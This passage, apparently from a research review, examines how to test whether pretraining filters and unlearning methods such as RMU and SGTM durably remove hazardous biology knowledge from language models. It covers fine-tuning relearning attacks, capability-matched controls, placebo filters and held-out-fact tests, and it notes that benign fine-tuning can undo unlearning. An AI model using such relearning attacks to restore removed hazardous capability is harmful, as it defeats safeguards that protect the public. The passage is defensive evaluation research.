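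The sweep matters because comparing only two models can mislead. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest token-filtered model, exam loss rose by 1.01 in biology and 3.04 in medicine. In their document-filtered model, it rose by 0.44 and 1.27. That is a rise in biology loss of 0.33 per unit rise in medical loss for token filtering and 0.35 for document filtering. By this rough calculation, token filtering has almost no advantage, though the two losses need not rise in proportion.

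Multiple-choice tests would have given Rathi and Radford little warning of any damage to biology knowledge. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, showed no noticeable drop on biology questions. The smaller models were too weak for such tests to show whether filtering had worked even on medicine, its target.

### Wikipedia without biology

Shilov and colleagues came closer than anyone else discussed here to testing whether missing adjacent science slows relearning. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, with biology as the target domain. They labelled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's own classification service scored highest. Articles labelled as biology contained 3.7% of the tokens.

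The weak filter removed only these articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Each model trained for the same number of steps, so the remaining topics made up more of the filtered models' training.

The method they were proposing, Selective Gradient Masking or SGTM, keeps the biology articles but confines what the model learns from them. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training then went as follows:

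- On an article labelled as biology, they set the gradients of all other weights to zero, so that only the reserved part learned from it.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- On the remaining articles, they trained the whole network as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which deleted whatever those weights had learned.

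This is meant to handle biology that the labels miss. Once the reserved part has begun to handle the subject, unlabelled biology should mostly update that part too, and deleting it removes this knowledge. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the model that remained after deletion knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

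To compare losses across subjects, they converted them into amounts of computation. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and, for each group of topics, fitted a curve relating the loss $\ell$ to the training compute $C$:

$$\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C(\ell) = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The compute penalty is one minus the ratio of $C(\ell)$ to the compute of the full unfiltered run. A 67% penalty on adjacent science means the model predicts such articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a third of the compute.

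| Model | Penalty on biology | Penalty on adjacent science | Penalty on general topics | Biology tokens to baseline loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The negative values mean that the filtered models did better than the baseline on general topics, because they had trained on more text about them. Even the weak filter reduced the model's knowledge of adjacent science, although it removed no articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or earth science. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the information biology articles contain about those subjects.

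The last column comes from fine-tuning all the weights on equal parts of biology and other articles until the biology loss matched the unfiltered baseline's. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens. The weak-filter model took 325 steps, and the strict-filter and SGTM models took 350. A model trained on all the data and then unlearned with RMU took only 50 steps, or about 13 million biology tokens.

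### What the two filters show about adjacent knowledge

The weak and strict filters make a rough natural experiment. Neither model had trained on articles labelled as biology, but one had kept most of its medicine, chemistry and earth science and the other had lost much of it. The model that had lost it took about 8% longer to learn biology. The gap between the strict filter and RMU then splits into two factors:

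$$\frac{350}{50} = \frac{350}{325} \times \frac{325}{50} \approx 1.08 \times 6.5 .$$

On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the two filters accounts for only about 4% of the gap. If filtered models relearned slowly mainly because they lacked adjacent science, the strict filter should have delayed relearning much more than it did.

The 8% may not all come from adjacent science. Articles on medicine or ecology contain a lot of biology, which the strict filter also removed. The strict-filter model was therefore trained on less biology as well as less adjacent science, and both would slow it down. The effect of adjacent knowledge alone should be smaller than the measured difference.

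Other features of the experiment may have hidden part of the effect. Half of the fine-tuning text was not biology, and Shilov and colleagues define everything other than biology as text to retain. If that half included medicine and chemistry, the strict-filter model was learning some of the adjacent science it lacked while it relearned biology. All the reported step counts are multiples of 25, so the gap between 325 and 350 may be just one measurement interval. The true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 50 steps.

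The threshold was also demanding. To catch up, the filtered models had to read the equivalent of about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens in the biology articles. Prior knowledge of chemistry probably helps little after that much biology, and might help more with a looser threshold. The result is evidence against a large effect of adjacent knowledge in one small model with one demanding threshold. It doesn't show how much harmless microbiology would help a seven-billion-parameter model with virology.

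SGTM left the model slightly worse on general topics than either filter did, so Shilov and colleagues worried that it might have relearned slowly because it was a weaker model overall. To check this, they repeated the fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, using step 8,500 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict filter, out of about 9,700 steps. They chose these checkpoints because their general loss was close to that of the finished SGTM model, though slightly higher.

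The SGTM model reached the baseline loss in about as many steps as the weak-filter checkpoint. Its biology loss stayed above the strict-filter checkpoint's for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore does not explain its resistance to relearning. At first, however, its biology loss fell faster than the weak-filter checkpoint's, and Shilov and colleagues think that SGTM may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

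However, the check matched the models on culture, geography and history, not on medicine or chemistry. The finished SGTM model had a 38% penalty on adjacent science, compared with 7% for the finished weak-filter model. The earlier checkpoints were also taken partway through a training schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end, and a partly trained model may respond to fine-tuning differently from a finished one.

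### How unlearning damages neighbouring science

Unlearning also harms adjacent subjects, in some cases badly. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Their target was the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. For adjacent knowledge they used the MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security, and the rest of MMLU served as general knowledge. They expressed the damage as a relative drop in accuracy,

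$$\delta = 100 \cdot \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} .$$

RMU reduced accuracy by 48.4% on the target and 27.9% on the adjacent subjects. These drops are more severe than they look, because a model that guesses still gets about a quarter of the answers right. Four of the methods reduced the model to guessing, and their drops were 55% to 59% on the target and 57% to 59% on the adjacent subjects. Compared with those drops, RMU took the model more than four-fifths of the way to guessing on the target and about half of the way on neighbouring science.

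This drop barely shows in an average over all of MMLU. If a model answers 60% of the adjacent questions correctly, a relative drop of 27.9% lowers its score in those subjects by 17 points. They are only three of MMLU's 57 subjects, so the overall average falls by 0.9 points. The one-point drop on MMLU that Li and colleagues found after applying RMU to Zephyr-7B is therefore compatible with severe damage close to the target.

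Ataee and Triantafillou also computed the average squared gradient of every weight on each kind of text, which measures how sensitive the loss on that text is to the weight. They then measured how much unlearning had changed these values. RMU changed them nearly as much on adjacent science text (6.04%) as on target text (7.05%), but by only 0.24% on general text. Such a change does not prove that the model lost any knowledge. Across the twelve methods, selectivity by this measure was almost uncorrelated with selectivity in accuracy.

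Glarou and Jaggi found a similar pattern in exam loss. Applying RMU to models they had already filtered raised the loss by a further 0.47 to 0.69 on biology answers, depending on model size, and by 0.07 to 0.15 on the other subjects.

### When a damaged model looks durable

Damage from unlearning can also slow relearning, as it did for the crude method in *Fast-NTK*, and so pass for removal.

Ataee and Triantafillou attacked eleven of their twelve unlearned models with the same amount of fine-tuning and recorded how much accuracy each regained on the target. The table's second column gives the change in squared gradients on general text.

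| Condition after unlearning | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged (three methods) | below 1% | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Changed mainly on target and adjacent text (RMU and four others) | 0.2% to 2.2% | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| Collapsed in general (three of the four methods) | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.000 to 0.012 |

The drops in accuracy imply that the original model scored about 0.56 on the target, so the RMU model had lost roughly 0.27. It regained 0.27, practically all of the loss. A variant called Adaptive-RMU had lost about 0.30 and regained 0.30.

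The collapsed models regained almost nothing, so judged by relearning alone, they would be the most durable in the study. One of them came from gradient ascent, which maximises the loss on the unwanted text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, had risen about a thousandfold on ordinary Wikipedia text. No developer would release such a model, and we cannot infer from its failure to relearn whether the hazardous knowledge is gone.

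The models that unlearning had barely changed also regained nothing, because they had lost nothing. A gain near zero can therefore come from a model that still answers the questions or from one that can't answer anything. A model from which the knowledge had genuinely been removed might make a modest gain from new learning, but Ataee and Triantafillou had no model that had never seen the target, so their experiment can't show how large that gain would be.

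Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, did have such a model, though for images rather than text. They used variational autoencoders, networks that learn to turn random numbers into images. They made one network, trained on handwritten digits from MNIST, unlearn the digit 1, and another, trained on celebrity faces from CelebA, unlearn male faces.

They then fine-tuned each unlearned network for 50 steps on just 20 pictures of the forgotten kind. Before and after, a classifier determined what share $p$ of 128 generated pictures were of that kind. They divided the change by the change in a network retrained without the forgotten pictures, which had the same fine-tuning:

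$$\frac{|\,p^{(50)} - p^{(0)}\,|}{|\,p_{r}^{(50)} - p_{r}^{(0)}\,|} .$$

A value of 1 means that the unlearned network recovered exactly as much as the retrained one.

On MNIST, every unlearned network recovered less than the retrained one. Gradient ascent scored 0.000, and the other five methods scored between 0.261 and 0.315. A network that simply lacked the digit should score about 1, like the retrained one, so a score of 0.27 means that something made the digit harder to learn than it would be for a network that had never seen it. Mandal and Gottwald instead read the low scores as a sign that their methods had really removed the digit.

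Damage to the network is the most obvious explanation for gradient ascent's recovery score. Mandal and Gottwald measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. The original network scored 20.7, and the network treated with gradient ascent scored 612. But damage doesn't explain the other recovery scores. The network treated with their own method, UNO, produced pictures almost as good as the original's, with a distance of 21.8, and still recovered only 0.270. The network that recovered the most had a distance of 267, after treatment with a method that alternates gradient ascent with ordinary training on the other digits.

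Another possible cause is that unlearning taught the network a new response, which fine-tuning then had to reverse. After unlearning, most of the random inputs that used to produce a 1 produced an 8. The retrained network had not learned this response. This is only a guess, and the data are limited. Mandal and Gottwald ran each attack once, and the five methods other than gradient ascent differed by at most seven pictures.

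The results for faces were the opposite. The unlearned networks scored between 1.33 and 1.53, so they recovered more than the retrained network, and Mandal and Gottwald conclude that they still held the forgotten attribute. That is plausible, but the retrained network is not a fair control here. Men make up about 43% of the faces in the test data. If the training data were similar, the network retrained without men was trained on far fewer faces overall and may have learned less about faces in general. The digit 1 is a much smaller part of MNIST, so leaving it out weakens the control less.

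### Large losses that fade in a few steps

Damage can slow relearning, but one of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments shows that a badly damaged model isn't always slow to relearn.

They varied whether the steps that raise medical loss shared the optimizer's running statistics with the ordinary training steps. These statistics are averages of past gradients that the optimizer uses to compute each weight update. When they were shared, each medical step affected later ordinary steps, and the ordinary gradients affected the medical steps.

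They compared the two arrangements with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. Losses in the table are relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. The last column shows how much medical fine-tuning each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering alone.

| Optimizer and model size | Averages | Biology loss | Medical loss | Fine-tuning needed |
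|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113 million | separate | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66× |
| Muon, 113 million | shared | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62× |
| AdamW, 113 million | separate | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93× |
| AdamW, 113 million | shared | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79× |
| AdamW, 224 million | separate | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35× |
| AdamW, 224 million | shared | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47× |

With Muon, sharing the averages made the increase in biology loss 45 times as large but left resistance to fine-tuning almost the same. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the difference between 1.62 and 1.66 is not meaningful. But if the delay in relearning had grown in proportion to the damage to biology, only an enormous amount of noise could have hidden it.

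The size of the losses suggests why they were so easy to undo. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 possible tokens would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8. Ignorance alone can't produce an increase of 25.6, so the model must have been giving the correct words much less probability than chance. Fine-tuning can correct this quickly by making common scientific words likely again, without teaching the model any biology or medicine. Before measuring their models' losses, Shilov and colleagues trained a small correction to the probability of each token in the vocabulary, so that they wouldn't mistake a few extremely low probabilities for missing knowledge.

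The model with the very poor biology score had therefore probably kept much of its biology, and could use it again once fine-tuning had repaired the probabilities. Its loss before fine-tuning was a poor measure of how much biology it could draw on while relearning medicine. This is clearer in the two larger AdamW models, where the one with far more visible damage to both subjects needed about a quarter less fine-tuning than the other.

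## Building a matched comparison model

Researchers have approximated a capability-matched control in several ways, from training both models on the same number of tokens to making their outputs almost identical. Stricter methods usually require more resources, and every method leaves some difference between the models that could affect relearning speed.

### Equal training tokens

Filtering shrinks the corpus, so a model trained on it once gets less training than the unfiltered baseline. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by repeating some text until their filtered models had trained on 550 billion tokens, the same number as the baseline. If the removed documents were of average length, the blocklist cut the main corpus from 500 billion tokens to about 458 billion. The filtered models would then have trained twice on about 42 billion tokens, or 9% of what remained.

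The baseline and filtered models therefore received the same number of weight updates and used the same compute. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the web page for the released baseline model, all other training settings were identical too. So a shortage of training cannot explain why the filtered models relearned slowly.

The subject matter still differs, because the repeated text comes only from text that passed the filter. Repeating it adds training on history, law and software but does little to replace the lost biology. The model also probably learns less from repeated text than it would from new text, although with only 9% repeated the effect should be small.

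### Equal share of science text

The next step is to replace the lost science with other science. O'Brien and colleagues did this for one of their filtered models in the last 50 billion tokens of training. According to EleutherAI, half of this text came from the web and half from specialised sources, with a collection of scientific papers supplying 23% of it. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the 4.96% of documents that the filter removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

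These replacements are close to the target domain because each contains at least two terms from the blocklist. The list includes ordinary terms from immunology and cell biology, such as "memory b cells" and "hematopoiesis". But the classifier rejected any document it scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the replacements probably contain little hazard-related text and little of the harmless biology that most resembles it.

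The table compares this model with three others from the same collection. The MMLU scores cover all 57 subjects. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The last column shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions whose answers are hard to guess.

| Model | MMLU | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | WMDP biology |
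|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 44.9% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% |
| Blocklist throughout | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 35.4% |
| Blocklist, then science replaced | 44.8% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 43.6% | 45.8% | 50.5% | 29.5% |

With the replacements, the MMLU score was almost equal to the baseline's, and the WMDP score did not rise. This is encouraging, but each model was trained only once. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier reviewing flagged documents from the start. Although this model kept more benign biology overall, it scored 43.9% on MMLU, a point lower than the model with replacements only at the end. Gaps of a point or two may therefore come from chance variation between runs.

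The replacement also affected only the last 9% of training. It put back roughly 2.5 billion tokens, again assuming documents of average length, whereas the blocklist had removed about 42 billion before that. To equalise the share of science, a developer would have to replace documents throughout the main corpus as well. Even then, a model wouldn't learn the same science from papers on plant genetics as from harmless papers on viruses.

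### Equal loss on benign text

Researchers can also adjust the safeguard until both models predict benign text equally well. Glarou and Jaggi compared token filtering with their own method, suppression, which takes steps against medical text during pretraining. They trained token-filtered models of 113 million parameters at several filtering rates and chose 15% because the model filtered at that rate matched the suppressed model's loss on general documents. They kept this rate for the next two model sizes. At 1,030 million parameters, they raised it to 20% and weakened the suppression steps.

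The table gives each model's loss relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. General loss is measured on running text, and biology loss is measured on exam answers. The threshold is again the unfiltered model's PubMed loss.

| Parameters | Method | General loss | Biology loss | Tokens to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Token filtering | +0.02 | +0.80 | 0.16 million |
| 113 million | Suppression | +0.02 | +1.01 | 0.39 million |
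| 224 million | Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.61 | 0.18 million |
| 224 million | Suppression | +0.03 | +0.73 | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.72 | 0.18 million |
| 521 million | Suppression | +0.04 | +0.70 | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| 1,030 million | Suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

General loss matches closely at the three smaller sizes, but biology loss does not match at 113 or 224 million parameters. The suppressed models were worse at biology by this measure at those two sizes, which might account for some of their slower relearning. At 521 million parameters, the biology losses also match, but the suppressed model still needed almost nine times as many tokens to relearn. At the largest size, the token-filtered model was worse on both measures, which should have slowed its relearning more,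 yet it relearned nine times faster. Missing biology knowledge therefore cannot explain the advantage of suppression at the two larger sizes, at least as far as exam loss measures that knowledge.

With this construction, changing one setting can match only one measure. A higher filtering rate removes more medical text and more biology text, so no single rate is likely to match both general loss and biology loss. A researcher who wants to match both needs a second adjustment, such as adding biology text to the corpus.

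Tuning an unlearning method takes much less compute than tuning a filter, because each trial starts from a finished model. For RMU, Glarou and Jaggi searched over learning rates, layers and the two constants in its objective. Among the settings with broadly comparable retained performance, they chose the one that took the most medical fine-tuning to undo, and they let RMU worsen general loss more than suppression did. This favours RMU in a comparison of durability, since the extra damage might slow relearning. Relearning still took far fewer tokens after RMU than after suppression at every model size.

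### Checkpoints with equal loss

Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. If one finished model is better at benign tasks than another, a researcher can replace the better one with an earlier checkpoint whose loss on retained text equals the other model's final loss. Shilov and colleagues did this by comparing early checkpoints of their filtered models with the finished SGTM model.

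The models that O'Brien and colleagues released would allow a larger test. EleutherAI lists 101 checkpoints for models in the main phase of training and 11 for the final phase. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, there is about one for every five billion tokens, which should allow a close match late in training.

When researchers match capability by using an earlier checkpoint of one model, the choice of model matters. An earlier checkpoint of the filtered model has less benign capability and was trained on slightly less of the target text that the filter missed. An earlier checkpoint of the unfiltered model was trained on much less target text. If researchers apply unlearning to that checkpoint, it may relearn more slowly simply because it had learned less of the target text before unlearning. The match would then remove part of the difference in exposure that the experiment is supposed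 to measure.

Which checkpoint matches best can also depend on the benign measure used. During the final phase, the unfiltered model's MMLU score rose from 42.8% to 44.9% while its LAMBADA score fell from 63.0% to 47.1%, so a checkpoint that matched another model on one test could be far off on the other. The fall in LAMBADA also suggests that the score depends heavily on the kind of text a model was last trained on, so the seven-point advantage of the model with replaced science may not mean that it learns faster.

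Finally, the learning rate has not finished falling at an earlier checkpoint, which was also a problem in Shilov and colleagues' check. A researcher could correct this by training briefly from the chosen checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to its usual final value. This takes much less compute than a new training run, but the extra training lowers the loss further, so the researcher has to start from a slightly earlier checkpoint than the one that matches.

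### Equal outputs

Two models that match on a few averages may still differ in ways those averages miss. Lee and colleagues went further and trained models to give the same probabilities for every next token, on both retained and target text.

In the Korean and arithmetic experiment described earlier, the models had 100 million parameters in the language setting and 300 million in the arithmetic setting. Lee and colleagues generated a million arithmetic examples, some as equations and some as short word problems, and mixed them with English text.

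In each setting they first trained a reference model, which learned from everything, and a never-exposed model. They then used distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's predictions instead of the actual next tokens. The never-exposed model was the teacher, and for each piece of text $x$ the student minimised

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

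Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every possible next token. The text included the target domain, so the student learned, for example, to predict Korean text as poorly as a model trained only on English.

One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. For both, the divergence fell to nearly zero.

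They then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on the target domain for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens in the language setting and two million in the arithmetic setting. They tried ten learning rates for each model, measured performance every five steps and reported the best result an attacker could have achieved at each point. The reference student relearned much faster than the random student and the teacher, both in this best case and at every individual learning rate.

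Because the students gave almost the same outputs, they began the attack with the same target accuracy, the same loss on retained text and the same errors, at least on text like that used for distillation. Their architecture, distillation and attack were also the same. They differed in the weights they had before distillation. The fast student's advantage must therefore come from something in its weights that did not show in its outputs.

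The random student's slow relearning helps to exclude another explanation, that distillation on target text taught the students something useful even with the teacher's predictions as labels. Both students were trained on the same target text, but the random student gained little from it.

### What equal outputs cannot rule out

The reference model's hidden advantage may be better general features rather than knowledge of Korean or multiplication. Its weights had been through a full pretraining run before distillation began, while the random student's had not. The longer training may have produced features that would help it learn almost any subject. Two models can make the same predictions even if their features differ in quality.

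In the language setting, the reference model had trained on twice as much text as the never-exposed model. If distillation then covered the whole corpus once, the student that started from the reference model had trained on about two billion English tokens in total, twice as many as the other student or the teacher.

The arithmetic setting is better balanced because extra English text replaced the missing problems. Addition and subtraction made up about an eighth of both models' training text, and both models trained for 1,000 steps, or about 100 million tokens.

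But this balance applies to the reference model and the teacher, not to the two students. With up to 1,000 further steps of distillation, the student that started from the reference model had about twice as much training as the student that started from random weights. It would be surprising if this explained the whole difference in relearning speed, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

A third student could show whether the reference student relearns quickly because of its earlier exposure to the target domain. It would start from a separate model, trained from a different random initialisation for as long as the reference model but never exposed to that domain, and then copy the same teacher. It would have good general features and matching outputs. If it relearned as slowly as the random student, the reference student's speed would have to come from its exposure. If it relearned quickly,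 the original result would be weak evidence of stored target knowledge. This control requires one extra pretraining run and a second distillation.

Even then, some of what the exposed models learned may be general scientific skill rather than hazardous knowledge. To reduce this problem, researchers could train the never-exposed models on similar but non-hazardous scientific text in place of the hazardous text.

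### Distilling the unlearned model itself

Most developers don't have a never-exposed model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues tried Unlearn-and-Distill, in which an ordinary unlearned model teaches a student that starts from random weights. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic setting, where unlearning had gone badly. The teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the target problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

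Lee and colleagues propose training a student to copy an unlearned model's outputs so that the unlearning lasts, but the student is also a useful control. It reproduces the unlearned model's behavior, including any damage to adjacent science, without inheriting its weights. A researcher could therefore measure savings against the student instead of having to find a filtered model with the same biology score. The method also needs far fewer labels than filtering. In the language setting, unlearning used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

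A distilled student has two weaknesses as a control. It may have had less training in total, as before, and it can learn target knowledge from a teacher that still reveals some. The first would probably make it relearn more slowly than a model that was never exposed to that knowledge, and the second would make it relearn faster. Distillation also takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues tried a variant that needs less, which starts the student from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, this variant used 60–80% of the compute of retraining, but it is less suitable as a control because the student keeps some of the original weights.

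### Re-teaching biology before the test

Another design would repair an existing filtered model instead of training a new one. This is a proposal, and it has four steps:

- Fine-tune one copy of the filtered model on benign biology papers until its biology loss equals that of the unlearned model.
- Fine-tune another copy on the same number of tokens from papers in an unrelated field, such as physics.
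- Check the target-domain score of both copies, in case the papers taught them some of the target.
- Attack both copies and the unlearned model in the same way.

The physics copy controls for the scientific style and extra training that a model also gets from fine-tuning on papers. If the biology copy reaches the threshold in half as many tokens as the physics copy, biology knowledge accounts for that factor of two. Any remaining gap between the biology copy and the unlearned model is better evidence of stored target knowledge. This comparison would replace the invented figure in the earlier split of a sixfold gap with a measured one.

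The WMDP benchmark comes with suitable text, a "retain set" of 66,360 general biology papers. Li and colleagues left out the forget set and papers that matched certain keywords. The forget set has about 6,200 tokens per paper, judging by the length of O'Brien and colleagues' attack. If the retain papers are similar in length, they contain roughly 410 million tokens. That is only about 1% of what the blocklist removed from the main corpus, so re-teaching might restore a biology score without restoring all the knowledge that the score is meant to reflect.

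The unlearned model should not get the same training, because benign fine-tuning can undo unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left their filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content from separate, harmless data, and attributes much of this to similar syntax. Feng and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on retained material may bring back forgotten material when the two are closely related, so training on biology papers may be even riskier.

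The same caution applies to *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which comes close to this design but uses benign biology as an attack. It describes fine-tuning three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and the original model for 200 steps on the WMDP retain set, WikiText or a small part of the forget set. None of the unlearning methods was robust to fine-tuning. The experiment had no filtered model, so it cannot show how much benign biology helps a model that has no hazardous knowledge to recover.

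*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) is a closer precedent for the order of the steps. It compares defended and undefended versions of Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, under a direct attack and under the same attack after two epochs of economics training. After the economics training and ten epochs of attack, the score for extracting forbidden content was 5.06% for the defended model and 6.50% for the undefended one. The defended model scored 5.38% under direct attack, so the economics training changed its result only slightly. The economics training was unrelated to the attack, much like the physics copy's training in the proposed design, but the comparison did not include training in an adjacent science.

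### A placebo filter

Re-teaching tests whether biology knowledge matters, while a placebo filter, also a proposal, would test whether removing text matters regardless of its subject. The developer would remove as much text as the real filter did, but from an unrelated field such as law, and then train a model for the usual number of tokens.

The placebo model was trained on the target domain, so comparing its relearning directly with a filtered model's would show very little. A better test is to apply the same unlearning method to the placebo model and the unfiltered baseline, then fine-tune both. If they relearn at the same speed, the smaller corpus and repeated text probably don't affect relearning by themselves. If the placebo model is slower, some of the durability credited to filtering may come from those side effects.

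The match has to cover the number of tokens removed as well as the number of documents. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues used probably removed long scientific articles, so a placebo that removed the same number of short web pages could remove far fewer tokens. Ideally, the text the placebo removes should also be as varied and well written as the text the filter removed, since losing good prose may hurt a model more than losing spam.

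A second version of the placebo would remove adjacent biology and keep the target domain. After unlearning, the model would have seen the target but lack much of the neighbouring science, which is the missing fourth case in the split described earlier. However, separating adjacent biology from the target is harder than removing law, and a filter that accidentally removed part of the target would also reduce what the model had to relearn.

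It may be easier to have the real filter remove less. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with a much looser classifier threshold, which removed 0.94% of documents from the main corpus instead of 8.42%. Removing so little should have only slight side effects. The drawback is more exposure to hazardous material, since this model scored 38.0% on the harder WMDP biology questions, compared with 35.4% for the strictest filter and 43.0% for the baseline.

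### A procedure for matching

Before training, researchers should choose the same architecture, tokenizer, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of training tokens for every model, since these are easy to match. They should then decide which subjects count as adjacent and measure general text, adjacent science and other science separately. They should test adjacent science with both running text and exam answers, because filtering can affect these differently. They can also fine-tune a copy of each model briefly on adjacent science and measure its loss again, which shows whether a poor initial score reflects missing knowledge or only badly adjusted probabilities.

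Comparing two models by exam accuracy takes many questions. If both answer about half the questions correctly, reducing the standard error of the difference in their accuracy to one percentage point takes roughly 5,000 questions, about eleven times as many as the school biology part of MMLU has. Loss on running text is usually more practical, because researchers can collect as many benign papers as they need.

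The tolerance should depend on how much a mismatch changes the result. Let $s$ be the change in $\ln T$, where $T$ is the tokens to threshold, for each unit of difference in adjacent knowledge. To keep the effect of a mismatch $\Delta b$ below a fraction $\varepsilon$, researchers need

$$|\Delta b| \le \frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{|s|}.$$

In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the two filters differed by 60 points in compute penalty on adjacent science, and relearning took 350 steps instead of 325. If adjacent science caused the whole delay, a mismatch of about 40 points would change relearning time by 5%, or about 20 points if the true delay was close to 50 steps. Those models would not have needed a close match. The acceptable mismatch could be much smaller for larger models or another threshold, so researchers should estimate it with at least two never-exposed or filtered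 models that differ mainly in adjacent science.

If an exact match isn't possible, the control should have slightly more benign capability than the unlearned model. It will then probably relearn a little too fast, which makes the savings an underestimate.

Repeating training with different seeds matters as much as the match itself. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned most of their main models with three seeds, which changed the order of the medical text, but pretrained each model only once. Their repeats therefore do not show how much two pretraining runs on the same data would differ. If tokens to threshold varied by about 10% between such runs, the 95% margin on a ratio would be a factor of about 1.3 with one run per method and about 1.2 with three. A twentyfold difference would be far outside either margin, but the 1.26-fold difference between token filtering and document filtering in their smallest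 models would fall within the one-run margin.

These repeats are practical only in small models. Assuming equal compute per token, pretraining one more of O'Brien and colleagues' models would take about as much compute as 1,800 of their attacks, whereas re-teaching with the whole WMDP retain set would take little more than one attack. Training a 113-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes nearly 15,000 times less compute than pretraining one of their models. Researchers could therefore train several seeds of the filtered, placebo and never-exposed models at that size, find out which mismatches change relearning speed, and then train one carefully matched pair at the size they care about.

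## Controls that avoid the need for a matched model

Even carefully matched models differ somewhat, and each extra pretraining run is expensive. Several designs avoid the need for a matched model by comparing a model with itself, or with a copy that differs from it in only a few facts. General ability then affects both sides of the comparison, so most of its effect cancels out.

### Held-out facts

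Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of a hundred historical events. Researchers fine-tune it on eighty of the dates and test it on the other twenty. Knowing one date, such as when Pac-Man came out, does not help anyone work out another, such as when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If the model gets more of the twenty right than guessing would explain, those dates were probably still in its weights. Unlearning suppressed all hundred dates together, so fine-tuning on some of them can undo the suppression of the rest.

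Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced this test because relearning time had no reliable baseline for telling hidden information from removed information. Their own standard uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question and $W$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

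$$I(W; Y) = 0 .$$

For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. After successful unlearning, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if it had dated from 1949. Accuracy on the held-out facts roughly measures how much the weights still depend on those facts. This standard applies only to answers that general knowledge cannot supply. Even a model with broad knowledge of history cannot reliably pick 1948 over 1949 unless it has stored the date, so the test needs no capability-matched control.

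Deeb and Roger built four datasets:

- Years contains events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU contains the exam's subjects, sorted into ten categories that share little information. The attacker trains on four categories and the test uses a fifth.
- WMDP-Deduped contains biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays contains invented people with random years of birth, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

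They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One was RMU, another trained the model on wrong answers, and gradient difference raised the loss on unwanted text while lowering it on text to keep. Their main results cover models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. They carried out the unlearning on plain sentences, then fine-tuned each model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others, repeating this with a second split. The original model had the same fine-tuning, which gives

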